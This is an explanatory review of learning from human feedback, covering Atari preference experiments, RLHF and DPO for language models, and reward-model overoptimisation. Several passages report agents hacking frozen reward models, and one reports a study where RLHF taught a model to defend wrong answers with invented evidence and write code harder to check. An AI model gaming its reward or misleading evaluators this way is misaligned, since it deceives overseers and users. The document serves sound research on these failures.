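Knox and Stone had also removed episode endings from their 30-state gridworld, but for a different reason. Their episodes ended when the agent reached the goal, so an agent that expected more praise had a motive to stay away from it. In the robot tasks and most Atari games, the episode ends in failure, so the same motive keeps the agent alive. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings because they helped the agent without any human feedback.

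The change probably gave the later team the earlier benefit too, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and in a continuing task the zero point doesn't affect which policy is best.

The Atari agents were also far-sighted (γ = 0.99), and no program could update every state of an Atari game. Knox and Stone had found that generous praise caused problems under those conditions, even in a continuing task. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss this, but they shifted the reward model's output to average zero, which removes any general surplus of praise and may be why their agents avoided the problem.

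Removing the endings caused a problem in Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and enemy vessels, picks up divers and must surface for air before it runs out. Ibarz and colleagues, who also removed the endings, found that their agents never learned to surface. The penalty for losing a game was small, and an agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot. In the original game, a player that runs out of air loses everything it might have earned afterwards, but when the game seems never to end, dying only interrupts it briefly.

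### Demonstrations and reward pits

A rater can only choose between things the agent has done. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross rooms full of traps to find keys and treasure. An untrained agent almost never reaches anything that scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues added this game and two others that demand a lot of exploration, Hero and Private Eye, to six of the original seven. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

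They remedied this by starting with demonstrations. A professional game tester had recorded between three and nine games of each title. The agent first learned to imitate these, then improved using a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, the program also created comparisons automatically by pairing a clip of the expert with one of the partly trained agent and labeling the expert's as better. The table shows average scores for these runs, in which a simulated teacher gave the other labels, alongside scores for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

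| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

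The agent with a learned reward beat the expert's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the three games in which the expert did badly. In Pong, the expert usually lost. The agent remained well behind in the games the expert played well. Demonstrations still made a large difference in the hard games, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Agent57 later learned even the exploration-heavy games from the score alone, given far more play.

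Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be especially useful in these games, because a person can see where the agent ought to go next and favour clips in which it heads that way. The labels show that the raters did favour such clips. But the resulting reward models contained what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent could keep collecting predicted reward for repetitive behaviour that made no progress. Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

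A reward pit is much like a positive circuit in the gridworld. In both, people reward progress towards a goal, and the agent finds a way to keep making progress without reaching it. The reward pit doesn't require a surplus of praise, since a rater comparing two clips can't favor both.

The same habit had helped in Enduro in 2017, when raters favoured progress towards overtaking other cars. The difference may be whether an agent can repeat the encouraged behaviour without doing the task. A car that keeps gaining on others will eventually overtake them, but a character can repeatedly walk towards a door without going through it.

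Some of the trouble came from raters whose preferences differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked deaths as bad, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. The raters also made plain mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the team added errors at those rates to the simulated teacher's labels, performance fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly changed in most games.

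Whether this behaviour counts as failure depends on whose goal matters. A person who dislikes watching the character die has expressed a real preference, and the agent acted on it. In Pong, though, nobody who favoured hitting the ball wanted the agent to miss it on purpose.

### Freezing the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour that raters have compared. As the agent learns, it does new things, and the model may mistakenly predict a high reward for some of them. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

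Ibarz and colleagues tested for this problem more directly by freezing the reward model from the most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes in it. Their predicted reward climbed while their true score collapsed, which is known as reward hacking. Far-sighted agents had failed in a similar way when trained on the frozen reward models of the Mountain Car trainers, and developers later ran into the problem with language models.

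Reward hacking still appeared when the reward model kept learning, especially with noisy labels, but it didn't last. As soon as the agent relied on a loophole, the rater began to see clips of that behaviour and preferred almost any other clip, so the predicted reward for it fell. The researchers concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback during training can prevent reward hacking in Atari games.

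That conclusion deserves some caution, because the frozen models in this test came from runs with a simulated teacher. Its labels were based on the true score, so they reflected every loophole that cost points, and it labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps. The human raters labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent usually completed another 1.2 million steps in between. They could correct a loophole only if a 1.7-second clip showed that something was wrong. The experiment shows that a reward model needs new labels as the agent changes, but it is weaker evidence that people would always supply the right ones.

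### What raters could judge, and what Atari supplied

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from their experience of running the study and didn't measure it. They did test whether comparisons are easier for the algorithm to learn from, by training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of a preference. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In Atari, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method worked consistently better.

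Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than the other, regardless of the rater or the environment. As Ibarz and colleagues pointed out, a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the reward model failed to learn how much more it was worth to surface with a full load of divers than to shoot another fish.

People needed some time to understand what a clip showed, and for very short clips this took most of the effort. Christiano and colleagues therefore lengthened the clips until viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Clips of one or two seconds were the best compromise for these games and robots, where a hit, a crash or a fall takes a fraction of a second.

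The instructions relied on this, telling raters to pick the clip in which "better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got there. Raters also played each Atari game for five minutes beforehand and received a list of what counted as good and bad play. Unlike the people who trained the virtual dog, they weren't supposed to consider what the learner usually did. A move whose benefit comes a minute later appears useless in such a clip. It can earn credit only if the agent reaches the benefit, the rater rewards that, and reinforcement learning passes the value back to the earlier move.

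Learning which earlier actions lead to later reward takes a great deal of practice, and practice in a simulator is cheap. For one Atari game, the team estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The 930 hours of play took roughly a day, because many copies of the game ran faster than real time. A physical robot would need 39 days of nonstop practice, and it couldn't withstand thousands of failures. It also couldn't safely try out a loophole so that a rater might notice it.

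The researchers hid the true score from the agents but could see it themselves. They used it to discover that human labels had failed in Q\*bert, that raters had created reward pits, and that the frozen reward models had loopholes. In the hacked runs, the predicted reward kept rising. Someone using human feedback because a task had no score would have seen only the predicted reward and whatever clips they watched.

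OpenAI warned in its announcement that the algorithm could perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looked correct, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the results so far were limited to very simple environments.

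## Language models: what was kept from the Atari method and what was changed

Two years after the first Atari paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons to train a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They argued that people express complicated goals in language, so learning from human feedback would have to work there too. Four of the eight researchers (Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving) had worked on at least one of the two Atari papers.

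OpenAI followed with two more papers, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The second introduced InstructGPT. Christiano co-wrote both, and Jan Leike, who had worked on both Atari papers, co-led the InstructGPT team. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a direct application of RLHF to language, and say researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games.

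The language model work drew directly on the Atari method, but it also had other sources. Stiennon and colleagues trace their kind of reward model to earlier work on ranking search results. The penalty for moving away from the starting model came from research by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue.

### From cheerful stories to general instructions

Ziegler and colleagues began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the easiest tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. The model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, about as many as for each Atari game. Raters then preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

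Summarising was harder. With 60,000 choices for each type of text, the model learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences straight from the text when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate.

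Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on Reddit posts and on the quality of the labels. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

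That comparison doesn't account for the work of collecting the labels, which took thousands of hours. The team couldn't put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers generated by the model. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and covered story writing, brainstorming, factual questions and many other tasks. For each of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which had the same number of parameters, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied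 no training labels had similar preferences, but they came from the same hiring services and were not a representative sample of the public.

### The parts of the method

| Part | Atari, 2017 | Text, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What raters compare | Two clips of 1.7 seconds | Two to nine answers to one prompt |
| Rule linking reward to choice | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, or its extension to four options |
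| How the policy learns | Reinforcement learning on predicted reward | The same |
| Starting policy | Random | Pretrained language model |
| When reward arrives | Every step | Once, at the end of the answer |
| Limit on drift | None | Penalty for leaving the starting model |
| Collection of labels | Throughout training | Throughout training in 2019, later in batches |

Researchers working on text had another reason to keep comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score each text from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the improving model. People had similarly judged the virtual dog's detour by what they had come to expect of the dog. Asking raters which of four texts is best avoids most of the drift, because all four come from the same moment in training.

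Starting from a pretrained policy was probably the most important change. A pretrained language model already writes fluent text, so raters can see differences worth choosing between from the start, which they can't with an untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge. The feedback mostly has to make some of the model's existing behaviour more common, which would explain why 5,000 choices were enough for style. The reward model also started as a copy of a language model, so it didn't have to learn English from the raters' choices.

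Giving one reward per answer removed the risk of positive circuits, but it meant the rater had to judge the whole answer, however long it was.

Ziegler and colleagues found it awkward to collect labels online, with raters labeling the current model's output while it trained. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model had often already learned from that person's labels. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting labels on the new policy's output.

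Raters were less able to catch and stop a failure than earlier trainers at the keyboard. Someone training a Tetris agent could notice a failure within a few pieces. In one overnight language model run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and the raters had no way to stop the run.

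### The penalty for drifting

The reward that the language model maximises has two terms:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer 2 points, β is 0.1, and training has made the answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and the model receives a reward of 1.54. If the answer had become less likely, the logarithm would be negative and the penalty would become a bonus. The average of this logarithm over the answers the model now gives is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution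 differs from another.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from always producing the same kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model learned from. In the style tasks, it also kept the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to score well on an automatic measure of cheerfulness, its output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

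InstructGPT's objective had a third term, which rewarded the model for still assigning high probability to text from its original training data. Without this term, the model got worse at some standard tests, such as translating French.

The Atari agents had no penalty for moving away from their starting policy. Those that learned from comparisons alone started at random, so they had no earlier skill to protect, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of skill that further training could damage. The penalty also limits what the language model can learn, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the reward model.

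### How far a reward model can be trusted

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with human raters by training several models with progressively weaker penalties. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually higher reward model scores tended to go with worse summaries. Agents had exploited frozen reward models in much the same way in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

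To measure this precisely would have taken far too many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a simulated teacher: a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against them, and used the gold model to score the results. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

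gold score = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the starting model scores 0, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score rises to about 1.8 at d = 4.5, falls to 1.1 at d = 9, and is back at zero by d = 12. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues also studied a simpler way of optimising, generating n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. They fitted a formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which supports the formula more strongly than a good fit to data already collected would.

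In these experiments, the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Models trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty limited the damage from over-optimization but did not make the reward model more reliable. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) asks how many comparisons it takes to make more drift worthwhile. Performance grows roughly as

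√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5. If K is large enough, performance then improves by only about 12%. Aouad and colleagues prove limits of this form for a simplified problem and find that the formula closely fits experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. All the answers in those comparisons came from the starting model, so the result shows how slowly a developer gains from more labels of the same kind. It doesn't cover labels on what the model does later.

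Both studies treat the simulated teacher as right by definition. They measure how a reward model fails to match its teacher, and do not cover cases where human raters prefer the worse answer.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set out the derivation. It starts from the same objective, reward minus a drift penalty, for which the best possible policy has a known form:

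π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer gets a probability of 0.88 when β = 0.5 and 0.62 when β = 2. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the best possible result.

DPO turns the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

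r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. That leaves

z = β ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

P(rater prefers the chosen answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the language model to make the raters' choices more probable, just as the Atari team adjusted its reward model. The model predicts a choice with probability 0.73 when z = 1. At β = 0.1, this requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to grow about 22,000-fold from its value at the start of training. If each answer is 100 tokens long, a change of about 5% in the probability of each token is enough.

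This looks like a return to the idea behind *Policy Shaping*, that feedback should change the policy directly instead of serving as reward. Mathematically the resemblance is close. Advise multiplies the agent's own probability for each action by a factor proportional to

[C / (1 − C)]^Δ

where C is the teacher's reliability and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus "wrong" ones. If Δ takes the place of the reward and β equals 1 / ln[C / (1 − C)], this is the same as the factor e^(r/β) in the formula behind DPO. A C of 0.8 corresponds to a β of about 0.7, and a C of 0.55 to a β of about 5. The less reliable the teacher, the closer the agent stays to what it would have done anyway.

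Advise stores its counts in a table, whereas DPO changes a network that also produces answers nobody has compared. Although DPO has no separate reward model, it assumes that raters choose according to a hidden reward, which the policy's probabilities come to represent. Standard DPO has no separate error rate like Advise's C, but some later variants add one, as the Atari team did.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse after drifting too far from the starting model, along a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues found. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study, so the curve shows a decline in an AI's ratings.

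### Do the labels need refreshing?

Ibarz and colleagues had concluded from their Atari experiments that a reward model needs new labels as the agent changes. Ziegler and colleagues tested this for text by comparing online labels, collected as the model trained, with offline labels, which covered only the starting model's output. Each figure below is the share of cases in which raters preferred the model trained with online labels.

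| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid continuation | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, without explaining the discrepancy. With either figure, fresh labels had no effect on style and seemed to help with summaries. The summary result needs some caution because training runs varied a great deal. In the same tests, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 by 60% to 40%.

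A plausible reason for the difference is that the style tasks needed only a small change in behaviour, so the reward model was still scoring text similar to its training data. The summarising model ended up copying whole sentences, which the starting model had done only sometimes.

Gao and colleagues estimated that if developers divide the same total drift d into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. With the invented values above and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.8. This estimate comes from the fitted curve, not an experiment, and assumes that every round works as well as the first.

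Developers began training on comparisons of answers from recent versions of a model before anyone had isolated the effect of doing so. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes retraining on such comparisons. The model trained this way did better in the first test, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer models to write the answers as training went on.

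Recent experiments usually generate new answers during training but don't collect new human judgements. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using an existing reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. When all the answers came from the starting model, the trained model won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with a reference model's. It won 83.1% when the latest version of the model generated new answers at every update, and 81.6% when it did so every ten updates. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, generating new answers every 100 updates worked as well as doing so at every update. These results support the earlier advice to work in batches.

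That reward model was also frozen, but it may have stayed reliable because training was short (1,500 steps) and the team kept the version that did best on held-out prompts. *CroCo* (2026), which trained models in several languages, found the opposite. Offline DPO improved the model and the gain lasted, while online DPO stayed close to where it had started. *CroCo* attributes this to the online model continually adapting to the biases of a fixed reward model. If that is right, fresh answers help only while the reward model can still score them reliably.

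*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could by itself explain the gap between online and offline training. Some of the apparent benefit of online training may also come from the separate reward model that labels new answers in repeated rounds of DPO, according to Zhang and colleagues. In their experiments, this model judged new answers more accurately than the policy's own probabilities did, although both had learned from the same comparisons. An offline learner given the reward model's judgements roughly matched repeated DPO in about 42% less training time.

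The strongest recent evidence for fresh labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, and with fewer than 20,000 choices they matched offline training on 200,000. A reward model trained on real human feedback made the choices in place of people. The method also selected pairs of answers about which its own reward model was uncertain. Selecting clips by disagreement hadn't reliably helped in Atari, but that finding may not carry over to text.

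Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive number to every reward signal to stop their model from collapsing partway through training. This kind of extra reward trapped the gridworld agent in a loop, but it can't do that to a language model because each answer receives only one signal.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds theoretical support for using fresh answers. It proves that sampling only from the starting model can lead to an exponentially larger overhead than sampling from the current model. Collecting new labels during training therefore matters for text, as it did for Atari, when the model moves far from where it began, though one set may be enough when the change is small, as in the style tasks.

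### Answers that take longer than a glance

Atari raters needed three to five seconds per comparison, but appearances could still mislead them. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand from the 2017 work that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The apparent quality of a text can differ much more from its actual quality.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured that gap. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, which is too little time for most people to read the whole passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could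 run.

RLHF made raters approve more answers but barely changed how many were correct. In one version of the question-answering training, the reward model was based on people's judgements of similar arguments. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, raters' approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. For programs, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

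The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but the reward model had learned to score answers by what convinces people, and training the language model against those scores made its output more convincing.

The programming result is less surprising than it sounds, because the models were rewarded when their programs passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how the students checked code. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters. People could judge the passages given enough time, since readers without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on quick human checks, but weaker evidence about answers that experts would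 get wrong however long they had.

Raters also find answers harder to compare as models improve. Over the 14 batches for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply. Two good answers may be equally good, or they may differ in ways that only an expert would see, and the label is the same in both cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists a preference for long answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in human comparisons. For fluent wrong answers, it recommends fact-checking and expert labels, both of which take much longer than choosing between two clips of Pong.

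### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers no longer need people to judge answers that a program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues rewarded mathematics answers for matching the known solution and used a reward model only for open-ended chatbot requests. Training on both kinds of task gave better overall results than training on either alone. OpenAI also combined several reward signals when training GPT-4o.

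For open-ended requests, human judgement often enters indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Its RLHF stage collects no new human labels and takes its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model built by combining human guidance with AI labelling. Leading companies still value their own human preference data, according to Lambert, but none of these documents states how much human comparisons contribute to training a leading model of 2026.

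*Rufus-Air* used reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward would act on the model's own current answers. It took the prompts for this stage from Anthropic's 2022 collection of human comparisons, but didn't train on the raters' choices.

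## What the cases share, and which findings depended on small state spaces

The agents in these experiments worked in environments as small as a nine-cell garden and as large as the whole range of posts on Reddit. The growth of the state space could explain whatever stopped working, but so could changes in the features, the people and the amount of feedback.

| Domain | States | Source of features | Who gave feedback | How much | True score? |
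|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot's chat room (2000) | No fixed number | Built by hand | 254 users | 3,171 signals for 63,123 actions | No |
| Sophie's Kitchen | About 10,000 | None (a table) | 18 players | 0.77 signals per action | Yes, a finished cake |
| Tetris, with TAMER | Up to 2²⁰⁰ boards | Built by hand | 9 trainers | About 15 minutes each | Yes |
| Mountain Car, with TAMER | Continuous | Built by hand | 19 trainers | Up to 60 episodes each | Yes |
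| Gridworld with a distant goal | 30 | One per cell | 42 online workers | Up to 300 steps each | Yes |
| Pac-Man, with Advise | Up to 10,000 | None (a table) | Simulated teacher | Labels on 10% to 100% of moves | Yes |
| Virtual dog's garden | 9 | One per cell | 180 people in each version | Ten short "days" each | Yes, a known best route |
| Bowling, with Deep TAMER | Screen images | Encoder trained on random play | 9 trainers | 15 minutes each | Yes |
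| Nine Atari games (2018) | Screen images | Learned during training | Contractors or a simulated teacher | Up to 6,800 comparisons per run | Yes |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Any post and summary | Pretrained language model | Contractors | 64,832 comparisons | No |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how much of an agent's behaviour people could judge. Tetris has far more possible boards than the kitchen has states, yet a trainer could judge nearly every placement. Cobot had only nine actions, but people did not respond to at least 95% of what it did.

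Only Cobot and the summarising model had no true score, and both had to learn from many people with different tastes. In these respects, Cobot's chat room in 2000 is closer to a modern chatbot's setting than the Atari games are.

### How much of the behaviour people judged

The gridworld had 30 states and four actions, so the trainer had 120 state–action pairs to judge. A session lasted up to 300 steps, enough to judge each pair 2.5 times if the agent had spread its steps evenly.

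Agents don't spread their steps evenly, though. The shortest route to the goal took 19 steps, so an agent that followed it five times would repeat the same 19 pairs and never try the other 101. The trainer would have watched every step but seen only 16% of the possible pairs. That was enough to teach the route, but not always enough to teach an agent what to do elsewhere.

The 2.5 figure also counts opportunities to judge, not keypresses. Knox and Stone kept any trainer who gave at least two signals per 100 steps, so a trainer could stay in the analysis with six keypresses in a full session.

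For the Atari games, the calculation uses the largest number of comparisons in a run:

6,800 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 steps = 340,000 steps

340,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.68%

Ibarz and colleagues treat the 340,000 as an upper limit. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the judging took about nine hours, while the agent played for more than 900 hours. They also point out that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

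The share of a language model's answers that people label depends on whether one counts only the answers it writes during training or also those it writes afterwards, which soon become far more numerous. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, covering roughly two million answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had asked one question, two million would be 0.4% of that week's answers. This rough estimate combines figures from two companies' systems, but it shows that even a very large set of labels covers little of what a popular model writes.

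In an early experiment on a small Pac-Man board, Griffith and colleagues cut their simulated teacher's labels from every move to one in ten. The gain from feedback with Advise fell from 0.77 of the maximum to 0.21. The board stayed the same, so low coverage can make feedback less useful even when the state space does not grow.

### When the reward model has to guess

If a person has judged nearly everything an agent does, the algorithm can rely mostly on those judgements. When people have judged only 0.7% of the agent's behaviour, a reward model has to estimate how they would judge the rest by generalising from the clips they saw. The model's errors are more dangerous than random mistakes would be, because the agent looks for whatever the model rates highest.

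Suppose all of an agent's possible behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent picks the highest-rated of ten behaviours, the model will overrate that choice by about 1.5 points on average. The average rises to about 3.2 points with 1,000 behaviours and about 4.9 with a million, even though the model is equally accurate in all three cases.

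Direct judgements reduce this problem in two ways. Averaging 2.5 independent judgements per behaviour would cut the typical error from 1 point to 1 / √2.5, or about 0.63. The trainer would also see the agent adopt an overrated behaviour and could start punishing it.

In practice the errors aren't independent. A reward model trained on hurried judgements may overrate every persuasive answer, and more judgements of the same kind won't correct it. Timing is another source of error. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit the short-term mismatch in some games. If the model predicts a reward slightly too early, for example as a character reaches for a key, the agent may learn to reach for it repeatedly without ever picking it up.

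Networks that generalise from images can also fail because of details that no person would notice. Ibarz and colleagues covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play, and this reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

High coverage wouldn't have prevented the positive circuits in the gridworld, however, because most of them came from moves that the trainers had praised, and judging more moves in the same way would have confirmed the praise. A designer can correct a model's bad guesses by collecting labels where it is wrong, but needs a different objective to deal with a loop that people have rewarded.

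### Sorting the findings

The findings divide into those about people, those about algorithms and those about the cost or speed of teaching.

| Kind | Finding | Does it hold in larger worlds? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rewards also encourage and guide | Yes, in other forms | People have these motives whatever the number of states |
| People | Praise outweighs criticism | Partly | It did in Tetris too, but far-sighted or badly behaved learners drew more punishment |
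| People | Feedback depends on the learner's recent behaviour | Probably | Raters' scores for text also drifted as the model improved |
| Algorithm | An agent that adds up praise may avoid the goal | Yes, if it can keep collecting reward | The arithmetic doesn't involve the number of states |
| Algorithm | Far-sighted learning works if the task never ends | Not reliably | The program updated all 30 cells about 40 times per move |
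| Algorithm | Counting labels copes with an unreliable teacher | Not in its original form | The counts grow only when states recur |
| Cost and speed | People can teach a task in minutes | Only with suitable features | Something else must carry each judgement over to new situations |
| Cost and speed | Feedback on under 1% of play can be enough | Yes, if practice is cheap | The agent needs millions of steps to use the reward model |
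| Cost and speed | New labels correct reward hacking | Only if raters can see it | A rater can't mark down a fault that looks like good work |

The findings about algorithms depended most on small state spaces, particularly when the program had to visit or update every state. Knox and Stone foresaw this and tested it by restricting updates to states near the agent. They suggested that researchers next try large worlds with discrete states, which would be easier to analyse than continuous ones. They also proposed starting every prediction at an estimate of the average reward, so that unvisited cells wouldn't look worse than familiar ones. They didn't test that idea, but the Atari teams later did something related by shifting predicted rewards to average zero.

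The findings about people depend less on the size of the state space, but they can still vary with the agent. Trainers respond to what an agent does, which depends on its algorithm and sometimes on the size of the state space.

### Other explanations for the same differences

Hand-built features are the most important alternative to small state spaces as an explanation for these findings. Without features such as the count of holes, a Tetris agent might have failed even on a much smaller board. Suay and Chernova came closest to changing only the size of the state space with their sorting robot, but they also described the objects differently in the larger version.

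How episodes end also matters. Surplus praise gave agents a reason to delay in the gridworld and Mountain Car, where episodes ended in success, but in Cart-Pole, where an episode ends when the pole falls, it would encourage the agent to keep the pole balanced. A comparison between a small goal-reaching task and a large survival task might therefore attribute to size a difference caused by how the episodes end.

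The gridworld trainers were online workers, and such groups can differ from week to week. At γ = 0, whether the task ends makes no difference to the agent, so Knox and Stone's episodic and continuing experiments were identical at that setting. Knox and Stone attributed the remaining difference in success rates, which was not significant, to chance or to a weaker group of trainers in the later experiment. A difference in results between two domains could have the same cause if different people trained in each.

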